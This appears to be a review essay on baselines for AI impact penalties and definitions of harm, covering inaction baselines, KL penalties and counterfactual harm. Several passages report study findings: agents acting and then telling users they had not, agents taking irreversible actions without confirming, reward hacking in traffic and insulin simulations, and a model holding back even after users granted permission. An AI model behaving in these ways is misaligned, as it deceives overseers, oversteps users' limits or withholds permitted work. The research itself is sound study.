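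*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures how bad an outcome is against a baseline value, which is the value, by the designer's true preferences, of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. Any outcome below this baseline is detrimental, even if a robot has only knocked over a vase. To distinguish such harm from a catastrophe, the paper adds a second reference point, orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. An outcome is more catastrophic the closer its value is to orthogonal value. If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that leaves the world at 98 has done some damage, while one that leaves it at 10 has undone most of what makes the world good for people.

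Impact penalties are based on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Marklund and colleagues add that people keep doing so, and that their preferences evolved to fit conditions such as the amount of oxygen in the air. These points support the assumption behind the inaction baseline for the world as a whole, but not for a car that is already moving when the agent starts driving.

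Their definition avoids the problem of offsetting because it compares values instead of states. Putting the vase back on the belt lowers the value of the outcome, and closing the door raises it. This works only because the definition includes the true preferences, which Marklund and colleagues assume would take a designer time and effort to write down. The definition is useful for analysing agents, but it does not supply the baseline that Lindner and colleagues called for, which would have to distinguish the two kinds of offsetting without a full account of what people value.

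## The agent's normal conduct as the baseline

An agent that takes over driving a moving car needs a baseline in which somebody keeps driving. The nearest alternative to inaction is what an ordinary driver would do in the agent's place. This fits the existing formulas because, as Krakovna and colleagues note, the policy used in an inaction baseline does not have to be the no-op. "Normal" is hard to define, since it can mean what agents usually do, what people expect them to do or what they ought to do. The penalty changes depending on which meaning is used.

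### What people expect

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, came to this baseline by asking when people feel an impact. Shah's answer was that news has an impact on people when it changes how good they expect their future to be. To find an agent's impact, we would compare what it did with what people expected it to do. Ordinary driving has almost no impact by this standard, since everyone on the road expects the other cars to keep moving. A driver who passes out and causes a pile-up has a large impact. The stepwise inaction baseline gives the opposite result. It compares each driver with one who has just fallen into a coma, so it counts every car that stays in its lane as having an enormous effect on the cars around it.

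Krakovna defended inaction as the baseline because it separates one agent's effects from everyone else's. Suppose that on a crowded bus one stranger steps on a passenger's foot and another steals the passenger's wallet. To isolate the first stranger's effect, we imagine that this stranger did nothing and the thief still took the wallet. Shah replied that expectations give the same answer in this case, because passengers don't expect any particular stranger to step on their foot. For driving, Krakovna proposed a baseline in which the other driver never left the garage. Shah objected that the roads in this baseline would always be empty, so every other car would count as an impact on anyone who could otherwise have driven at 120 miles an hour.

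Krakovna's main reply was that expectations are counterfactual too. A designer would have to model how events would have gone if the agent had behaved as expected, which is no easier than modelling inaction. The designer would also need a lot of information that people may find hard to give. Sometimes there may be no definite expectation, as when someone is surprised by a friend's behaviour but also feels that they should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to turn the idea into code, and had offered it to explain what feels like an impact, not to prevent catastrophes. Shah concluded that perhaps no natural baseline exists.

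Expectations also change with experience. If an agent wipes a shared drive every Friday, its users will soon expect it, and by Shah's standard the next deletion has little impact. An agent penalized only for surprising people could reduce its penalty by misbehaving regularly.

### A simple trained policy

In the discussion of Vika's post on baselines, Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the no-op at each step, which would not require asking people what they expect. The penalty would then compare the agent's action with what the simple policy would have done from the same state. Turner thought this would help encode "what should happen normally", and that the agent's task would then be to improve on the simple policy.

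Suppose a designer trains the simple policy on people who do each task competently. It then gives the right answer in four cases that no single one of the earlier baselines handles:

| Case | What the simple policy does | What the penalty discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | Lets the dish pass | Taking the dish |
| Rescued vase | Leaves the vase off the belt | Putting it back |
| Open front door | Shuts the door on the way out | Walking off and leaving it open |
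| Red light | Brakes | Driving through |

The policy succeeds in these cases because competent people know which effects are the purpose of a task, and a baseline learned from their behaviour reflects that knowledge. But the designer has to choose whose behaviour to use. If the drivers in the training data often run red lights, running red lights will count as normal. If nobody has done a task before, there is no ordinary conduct to learn from.

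Vika took a baseline to describe what happens by default, not what should happen, and compared an agent that does nothing with one that was never deployed. On this view, if someone dies while the agent does nothing, the death is not part of the agent's impact. A commenter objected that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not saving them. Vika suspected that the difference came from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility, and asked whether the question would still arise without that word. Turner asked how anyone knows what should happen. The same question applies to Turner's proposal, since a record of behaviour shows only what usually happens.

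Suppose a robot has brought the residents of a care home their pills every evening for a year, and tonight it skips one room. If the baseline is the robot doing nothing, delivering the pills counts as a deviation and skipping the room does not. If the baseline is what the robot ought to do, skipping the room is the deviation. The same is true if the baseline is what the robot usually does, because it usually delivers. But suppose robots of this model usually leave the pills in the corridor, where some residents never find them. A baseline of usual conduct would then penalize a robot that knocks on the door and hands the pills over.

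The choice between "by default" and "should" therefore determines whether an agent is penalised for its omissions and for behaving better than its peers. Usual conduct is an appealing compromise because it counts the skipped room against the agent and a designer can measure it without making value judgements, but it fails when the usual conduct is bad.

### Usual conduct and required conduct

Robert Nozick discussed such a case in *Coercion* (1969), an essay on what distinguishes a threat from an offer. He proposed that a threat makes the consequences of someone's action worse than they would be in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer makes them better. In one of his cases, an owner beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day the owner says there will be no beating tomorrow if the slave does a certain thing now. This is an offer compared with what usually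 happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is that nobody beats the slave at all.

"Expected" can mean either predicted or required, and here the two meanings conflict. The slave predicts a beating but is entitled not to receive one. Nozick tentatively suggested using whichever of the two courses of events the person receiving the proposal prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat. This rule is harder to apply to an impact penalty, because the penalty covers everyone the agent affects and they may prefer different courses. If a designer trained a simple policy on the owner's past behaviour, the baseline would include the daily beating, and an agent that took over from the owner and beat nobody would incur a penalty.

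People often mix the two meanings of "normal" when they judge causes. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, in *Cause and Norm* (2009), discuss an experiment about a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. The rule against professors taking pens can explain this judgment, but frequency can't, since both groups usually take them.

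Another of Hitchcock and Knobe's cases involves no wrongdoing. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. When both do, people tend to name the red wire as the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people look for causes by imagining something abnormal replaced by something normal, and that people's sense of what is normal combines statistics, moral and social rules, and the proper functioning of things. They think this habit is useful because it directs people to what they should change.

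Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock build normality into a formal definition of causation in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015). They add to a causal model a ranking of possible worlds from more to less normal. Roughly, an event counts as a cause only if there is some world $w$ in which the event is absent and the effect does not follow, and which is at least as normal as the actual world $w^*$:

$$w \succeq w^*$$

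For example, suppose a plant dies because nobody watered it. The hired gardener's omission is a cause, because a world in which the gardener waters the plant is at least as normal as the actual one. A passing stranger's omission is not a cause, since it would be less normal for the stranger to climb the fence and water it.

Vika wants the baseline to filter out effects that the agent did not cause, without specifying what should happen. This is difficult if Halpern and Hitchcock are right that deciding what an agent caused by an omission already requires a ranking that may contain rules and values. A designer can avoid this difficulty by using a narrower notion of cause, on which an agent causes only what would not have happened if it had done nothing, but then a gardening robot that lets every plant die did not cause their deaths.

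### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models already penalize departures from normal conduct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model on a reward that reflects people's judgements of its answers. They also keep a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training, and penalize the new model for moving away from it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the objective as

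$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $U$ is the reward, $\pi$ the new policy, $\pi_0$ the reference policy and $\beta$ the penalty's scale. The deviation measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in a given state is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The sum covers every action $a$ open to the agent, and the penalty averages it over the states the agent reaches.

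Suppose users ask an office agent to tidy a shared folder. The reference policy archives old files 90% of the time and deletes them 10% of the time, while the new policy does each half the time. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is

$$0.5\,\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\,\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

With a penalty scale of 10, the agent loses about 5 points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the penalty is large when the new policy often takes actions that the reference policy rarely takes. If the reference policy also deleted files half the time, the divergence would be zero.

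The penalty measures how unusual the agent's behaviour is, and its formula contains no term for what happens to the files. If the agent hasn't looked inside the folder, it gets the same penalty for deleting duplicates as for deleting the only copy of a contract.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that small differences between an agent's actions and those of a reference policy can lead to large differences in outcomes. One of the paper's agents controls a simulated insulin pump for patients with type 1 diabetes. Its reward gives too much weight to saving money on insulin, while the true reward, which the agent never sees, measures the patient's health. If the agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy, its actions remain similar, but the patient's glucose level can drift far outside the healthy range.

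Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, a quantity called the occupancy measure. This comparison covers results as well as actions, because a patient's glucose level is part of the state. They also ran a traffic simulation with a standard model of human driving as the reference policy. The agent's reward was average speed, and without a penalty its cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could flow freely. The table gives the true reward in thousands, and higher is better.

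| Training | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters. In traffic, the penalty on actions did nearly as well as the one on occupancy, so ordinary driving can serve as a reference where inaction can't. With the insulin pump, the penalty on actions did not improve on the reference policy. These results are for the best scale the researchers tried, judged by a true reward that a designer would not normally have.

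For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge as developers train agents that use tools over many turns. Even the occupancy penalty measures only how unusual a policy is, so it would also penalize a pump that kept glucose much steadier than the reference policy did.

The result also depends on how good the reference policy is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a poor reference policy limits how well the new policy can perform. Lowering the scale removes that limit but lets the agent exploit errors in its reward. A designer without a good example of normal conduct therefore has no good setting for the scale.

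### Agents that pause, ask or abstain

In 2026 several groups studied when a tool-using agent should hold back. Most of their designs rely on rules about permission or reversibility instead of the agent's usual conduct, and each assumes some default for doubtful cases.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian make the agent pause by default whenever something the next step requires is missing. A checkpoint outside the model blocks a tool call if a required detail is absent, if the agent can't confirm the current state, or if the user has not approved a high-impact step. They tested this on 120 hazardous and 24 safe scenarios, and compared it with no policy and with a written instruction to be careful. Each cell in the table below gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent held back, then the share of safe ones it completed.

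| Model | No policy | Written instruction | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |

Without a policy, Llama usually went ahead, while Claude usually held back even when the user had given permission. A baseline of usual conduct would depend on which model the designer sampled. The second figures are rough, since each of the 24 safe scenarios counts for about 4 percentage points. Whoever deploys the agent sets the checkpoint's default, because they decide which steps count as high-impact.

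*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so the agent should act in one and abstain in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for abstention. They abstained no more reliably when acting would have changed something than when it would only have produced a report. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took the action and then told the user it had not.

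*Task Success Is Not Enough* makes asking the default for ambiguous requests and counts any change made before the user clarifies as a breach. The models committed a breach in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, despite instructions to ask. The conduct this test requires can differ from what is usual. If a user asks an agent to move a meeting that outside partners attend, sending the partners new invitations counts as a breach, though many human assistants would routinely send them. The paper describes its boundary between acceptable actions and breaches as an explicit default that others can audit, not as correct everywhere, and also reports results under more permissive rules.

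Other designs base the default on whether an action can be undone. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels every tool by its effect. An agent may make correctable changes after reading the current state, but must propose an irreversible one and wait for the user to confirm. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients can't unread it. Before training, a small open model made 94 unconfirmed irreversible calls in 498 tasks. Training on correct examples raised its success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, but only from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. The paper found that the model had partly tied asking for confirmation to the tools' names.

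*POLAR* (2026) scores how far a tool call can be undone. If the full weight is 1, a call with an exact inverse scores 1, and a call that a later action can only compensate for, with 30% of the value still lost, scores 0.7. Irreversible calls and calls with external effects score 0. The score implicitly uses the state before the call as its default, as a starting state baseline does. A sales assistant who emails customers all day would score 0 on every email because emails have external effects, even though sending them is a normal part of the job.

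An agent can also carry a default from a setting where it was appropriate into one where it isn't. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents not to keep asking for confirmation during small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The agents wrote notes for later sessions, and the researchers then gave them simulated high-stakes tasks. Two Claude models skipped the necessary check before taking an irreversible action in under 1% of runs without the notes and in 35% to 81% of runs with them, depending on the model and the type of task. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. A designer who builds a baseline from past conduct could make the same mistake by treating low-stakes and high-stakes situations as alike.

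Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use abstention itself as the baseline. They propose an AI system that only makes predictions, with a guardrail that compares the probability of a specified harm $H$ if the system releases a prediction with its probability if the system withholds it:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{withhold})$$

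The logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. If releasing a prediction raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, $\Delta$ is about 0.70, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 withholds the prediction.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes abstaining is the cautious option. When abstaining is risky, they say, the threshold needs a separate analysis and the agent needs a conservative default action or policy. An agent driving a car, for example, would need a default that keeps driving.

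## Harm to a person and the default it is measured from

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose works only once someone has specified the harm it should prevent. Specifying the harm requires a definition of harm and a default to compare with how a person fared.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of harm. In 2012 Ben Bradley called the concept a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern reply that a definition is now needed more, because autonomous systems lack people's informal understanding of harm and lawmakers rely on the word. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act contains the words "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

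### The counterfactual comparative account

The most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an act harms people if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Suppose an agent does $x$ and the outcome is $o$, whereas if it had done $x'$ the outcome would have been $o'$. The act harmed the person if

$$u(o) < u(o')$$

where $u$, the utility, is a number for how well off the person is. This gives the right result for the surgeon who saves a crushed arm, since the patient would have been worse off without the operation.

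The account fails in cases of preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack had not, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. On this account, the heart attack therefore did not harm him, although it killed him. In a similar example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone mistakes a refugee camp for a rebel camp and bombs it just before the rebels next door would have killed everyone there.

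The account also treats failing to benefit people as harming them. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so Batman's decision counts as harm, though most people would say he merely failed to do Robin a favour. If an AI agent used this definition, almost anything it did would count as harmful, since it could nearly always have given somebody something.

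### Harm as a bad state

Some philosophers hold a non-comparative view, on which harming people means causing them to be in a bad state, regardless of how they would otherwise have fared. Elizabeth Harman's list of such states includes pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. This view resolves both problem cases, because the list includes death but not lacking golf clubs.

Seana Shiffrin, another defender of the non-comparative view, discusses a case in which a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river. On this view, the rescuer harmed her because a broken arm is a bad state, even though she would have died without the rescue. People who accept this result can still say the harm was justified.

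The main objection is that a person can be harmed and still be well off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a thief who steals half of a lottery winner's jackpot. Having half a jackpot is not a bad state, but the theft surely harmed the winner. They argue that anyone who calls states bad in themselves must choose a level of utility below which states are bad, and then a loss that leaves someone above that level cannot be a harm. They also point out that the view still relies on counterfactuals, because formal theories of causation use them to determine whether an act caused the bad state.

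Harman's list also presupposes a standard of health. To apply it, we have to know which conditions are diseases, and naturalists and normativists about health disagree on that. Some philosophers define disorder partly by the harm it does, so combining their definition with Harman's would be circular.

### A default action

Richens and colleagues keep the comparison but choose the alternative in advance. They compare what the agent did with a default action, written $\bar a$, which may be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following a clinical guideline. In a simplified form, the harm done by action $a$ when the outcome is $y$ is

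$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P\big(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y\big)\,\max\big(0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\big)$$

Here $y^*$ is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and $P$ is its probability given what actually happened. Because of the "max" term, only outcomes better than the actual one count towards harm. Replacing that term with $\max(0, U(y) - U(y^*))$ gives the benefit.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The default action is no treatment.

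| Treatment | Survive | Benefit: live, but would have died untreated | Harm: die, but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. That difference is 30 percentage points for both treatments, so an agent that maximizes survival has no reason to prefer either. Doctors prefer Treatment 1. An agent will too if its designer subtracts $\lambda$ times the harm from its utility, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent should avoid harm. With $\lambda = 1$, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

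Richens and colleagues prove that adding a fixed penalty for deaths under Treatment 2 cannot reliably produce the same behaviour. Under mild assumptions, for any score that depends only on actions and outcomes, the environment can change so that the agent maximizes the score by doing needless harm, meaning harm it could have reduced without lowering expected utility. Retraining the agent in the changed environment does not help. To avoid needless harm in general, the agent needs a model of what would have happened under the default action.

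The default action resolves the golf-club case. If Alice has no obligation to give Bob her clubs, the default is that she keeps them, and keeping them does no harm. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over. Richens and colleagues handle preemption by allowing some of an act's effects to be ignored. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have. To find the direct harm of Alice's theft, we ignore the fact that it stopped Eve. Bob would then have kept his clubs under the default action, so Alice harmed him.

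Richens and colleagues do not give a general method for choosing the default action. They say that a question about harm usually implies one, and illustrate this with variations on the medical example:

| Case | Default action they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A patient receives Treatment 1 and dies | No treatment | No harm |
| Guidelines require Treatment 1, the doctor gives nothing, and the patient dies | Treatment 1 | Harm |
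| A doctor follows guidelines and gives Treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction | No treatment | Harm |
| A bystander with no duty of care gives nothing, and the patient dies | No treatment | No harm |

The negligent doctor and the bystander do the same thing with the same result, and their defaults differ only because the doctor has a duty. But duty alone doesn't settle the default. The guidelines set the default for the negligent doctor, but not for the doctor whose patient has an allergy.

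### A default utility

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, $d$, which is a level of well-being. An agent that does $x$, with outcome $o$, harms a person if two conditions hold:

- **H1:** The person ends up below the default, so $u(o) < d$.
- **H2:** Doing $x$ rather than some alternative $x'$ caused $o$ rather than a better outcome $o'$, so $u(o) < u(o')$.

They speak of strict harm if a further condition holds:

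- **H3:** The person would not have been even worse off under the alternative. If $o''$ is what would really have happened had the agent done $x'$, then $u(o) \le u(o'')$.

Under H1, failing to benefit someone is not harm if it leaves them no worse off than their default. If Robin's default is to have no golf clubs, he is not below it when Batman keeps them, so Batman does not harm him. H2 is needed because a default can be out of reach. Beckers and colleagues set the default for every patient as being alive and healthy. An operation that can give only temporary relief leaves the patient below that default, but if the surgeon had nothing better to offer, H2 is not met and the operation did no harm.

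"Caused" in H2 has a technical meaning that Halpern developed. To test whether an act caused an outcome, we imagine a different act, and we may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were. In Batman's case, the cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

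Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts of harm. For a given alternative, the amount is

$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d,\, u(o')) - u(o)\big)$$

The harm an act does relative to one alternative is how far the actual outcome falls below the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. The harm the act does overall is the largest such amount over all the alternatives.

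### The autonomous car

A car is driving Bob along a motorway when it detects a stationary car ahead. Its software assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take control, but the collision is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is hurt. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 0.5 to this outcome, 0 to hitting the stationary car, which would have hurt him more, and 1 to escaping unhurt.

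Suppose that the car could only steer into the fence or do nothing, and that the default is for Bob to be unhurt, so $d = 1$. H1 holds because Bob's utility of 0.5 is less than 1. For H2, we imagine that the car did nothing, but hold fixed that it never hit the stationary car. Bob would then have been unhurt. Steering into the fence therefore caused his utility to be 0.5 rather than 1, and the car harmed him by 0.5. But if the car had really done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and Bob's utility would have been 0. H3 therefore fails, so the harm was not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

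Bob disagrees. He says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again. If he is right, the car had a third option whose real outcome was 1. H3 then holds for that option, and the car strictly harmed him. The result depends on the definition, the options and the default:

| Definition and default | Options for the car | Did it harm Bob? |
|---|---|---|
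| Counterfactual comparative account | Fence or nothing | No |
| Default action: do nothing | Fence or nothing | No |
| Default action: alert Bob | Fence, nothing or alert | Yes, by 0.5 |
| Default utility of 1 | Fence or nothing | Yes, by 0.5, but not strictly |
| Default utility of 1 | Fence, nothing or alert | Yes, strictly, by 0.5 |
| Default utility of 0.5 | Either set | No |

Engineers could test whether Bob could have avoided the crash, but whether his default is 1 or 0.5 depends on a judgment about what a passenger could expect in that situation. Someone who thought a passenger could expect no better than surviving with moderate injuries would choose 0.5.

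### Objections to both defaults

Beckers and colleagues reject default actions as a baseline for harm because doing the right thing can still cause harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the recommended medicine and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The obvious default action is to follow the guidelines, which is what the doctor did, so the comparison gives zero harm even though the medicine clearly harmed the patient.

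For example, let the untreated illness have a utility of 0.7 and the reaction a utility of 0.2. The harm is 0 if the prescription is the default action, but 0.5 if we use a default utility of 0.7. Richens and colleagues reply that their default action is only a point of comparison and doesn't have to be the action the doctor should take. With no treatment as the default action, their definition also gives a harm of 0.5. This answers the objection, but only because they choose the default after seeing which comparison gives the right result. An agent that has to predict harm before it acts would need the default chosen in advance.

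The case also shows a limit of baselines built on an agent's normal conduct. The doctor did exactly what a good doctor would do, so we find nothing wrong when we compare the doctor's conduct with good conduct. To detect the harm, we have to compare the patient's condition with some other condition instead.

If no treatment is the default action, a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody. Beckers and colleagues point out this drawback in *Quantifying Harm*, and the inaction baseline shares it. They instead take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every other option. Treatment 1 then harms the 16% of patients who die under it but would have survived under Treatment 2, and Treatment 2 harms the 20% it kills. If patients' responses to the two treatments are independent, withholding both would harm 46% by the same method, since half of untreated patients die and at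 least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of those.

Richens and colleagues object that this is not how medicine describes the harms of a drug. Researchers usually compare a drug with a placebo, and if it works less well than another drug for some patients, they call it less effective for those patients, not harmful. Both usages seem legitimate. A regulator approving a drug wants to know whether it is worse than no treatment, while a patient whose doctor chose the wrong drug will compare it with the right one.

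Richens and colleagues also give counterexamples to the default utility. In one, a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The second one kills him. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so H1 and H2 imply that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the officer could not have saved him. H3 doesn't block this verdict, because the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had attempted a rescue. The test for causation is at fault, because it lets us combine facts that could not have occurred together.

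Suppose Bob has \$1. Alice steals some money from him by hacking his credit card, and Eve, taking pity on him, gives him the same amount, so he ends up with \$1. If his default is \$1, H1 fails and the definition does not count the theft as harm. To count the full theft as harm, we would have to set his default at \$1 plus whatever Alice stole, so a larger theft would entitle him to a higher default. Any definition based only on the person's final condition has this problem, since somebody else may have repaired the damage by then.

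### Choosing the default

Beckers and colleagues use a case about tipping to show how much depends on the default. Batman considers tipping his waiter but decides to keep the money. The causal structure is the same as in the golf-club case, and the utilities can be the same too. It sounds natural to say that Batman harmed the waiter if this happens in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always receive them, but not if it happens in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The default utility accounts for the difference, because it includes the tip only in the United States. The default can also change within the golf-club case. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs at the start of every season, he can reasonably expect them, and Batman harms him by keeping the clubs.

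*Quantifying Harm* works through the tipping example with numbers. Alice's bill is \$100 and the customary tip is 20%. Each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter, so the default is 0.2. If Alice has only \$5 and gives \$1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, since \$5 is the most she could have given. If she has \$30, any tip of \$20 or more does no harm. The paper also allows the default to be a range. If guests at a child's birthday usually bring presents worth \$15 to \$20, a present in that range neither harms nor benefits the child.

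The choice of default can also reverse a medical decision. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5. An operation would restore full health, with a utility of 1, but has a 10% chance of killing the patient, with a utility of 0. The expected harm depends on whether the default is the patient's normal health or the state to which the patient has become accustomed:

| Default | Harm from the medicine | Expected harm from the operation |
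|---|---|---|
| Normal health (1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Accustomed state (0.5) | 0 | 0.05 |

An agent that minimizes expected harm recommends the operation when the default is normal health and the medicine when the default is the state the patient is used to. The patient's body and the risks of surgery are the same in both rows.

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default. They say that many factors can bear on it and that reasonable people can disagree. If two people dispute whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain does harm, they may be using different defaults. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength of the definition, and it does help people see what they disagree about. It is less useful to someone building an agent, who has to set the default to a specific number. *Quantifying Harm* calls for empirical and philosophical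 work on what determines the default. An account of normal functioning might supply it when the outcome is a person's health, but is unlikely to when the outcome is a tip.

### Three treatments ranked in a circle

A default can also cause trouble by changing from one comparison to the next. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis. They rank six outcomes from worst to best:

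1. Death within a year
2. Tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
3. Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. Latent tuberculosis
5. Cure with side effects
6. Cure without side effects

The results in the example are:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (outcome 1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (outcome 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop resistance to strong antibiotics (outcome 2), 1/2 recover with side effects (outcome 5) |
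| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop resistance to weak antibiotics (outcome 3), 1/6 recover without side effects (outcome 6) |

Under the counterfactual definition of harm, a new treatment harms a patient if the patient would do worse with it than with the current standard of care. Doctors switch to the new treatment if it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. A trial shows how many patients have each outcome under each treatment, but not how any one patient would have fared under both, so researchers can only calculate bounds on how many patients the new treatment benefits or harms.

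If the standard is no treatment, the half of patients whom strong antibiotics cure are all better off with them. The other half develop a resistant infection, which is better than death but worse than latent tuberculosis, so they are better off only if they would otherwise have died. At most 1/6 of all patients both develop a resistant infection and would otherwise have died. Strong antibiotics therefore benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, and doctors adopt them.

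Strong antibiotics are now the standard. Weak antibiotics benefit the half of patients who would have developed resistance to the strong ones, and up to 1/6 more, who recover without side effects instead of with them. The share who benefit is again between 1/2 and 2/3, so doctors switch to weak antibiotics. But weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment, which is where the doctors started, even though each of the two switches reduced harm relative to the standard at the time.

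Sawant and Stensrud attribute the circle to a definition that counts how many patients do worse but ignores by how much, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. The circle also requires the standard of care to change. If doctors compared both kinds of antibiotic with no treatment throughout, the strong ones would harm at most 1/2 of patients and the weak ones at least 2/3, and there would be no circle. The definition Richens and colleagues propose avoids the circle when the default action stays the same, because each treatment then has a single score.

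Sawant and Stensrud recommend a definition based on expected utility, which they call interventionist harm. On this definition, a new treatment is harmful if patients do worse with it on average than with the standard of care:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{new}}] < \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{standard}}]$$

Here $U$ is the utility of a patient's outcome under each treatment, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all patients. A good trial can measure both averages, and averages cannot form a circle. The ranking depends on the utilities, however. If each outcome's utility is its position in the list, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. Other utilities that respect the same order give opposite rankings:

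| Utilities of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Sawant and Stensrud designed this hypothetical example to produce the circle as cleanly as possible. The circle arises under a wide range of assumptions about how patients' outcomes under different treatments are related, and disappears only if those who do best under one treatment do worst under another. Their alternative, expected survival, cannot distinguish a treatment that kills people from one that does not if both save the same share of patients, as Treatments 1 and 2 in the earlier example do at 80%. It also needs a default, which here is whatever treatment doctors currently use.

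### Harm penalties in reinforcement learning

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the counterfactual definition into a penalty. Their agent receives

$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta \cdot \Pr\big(Y_t(a) < Y_t(a') \mid X_t\big)$$

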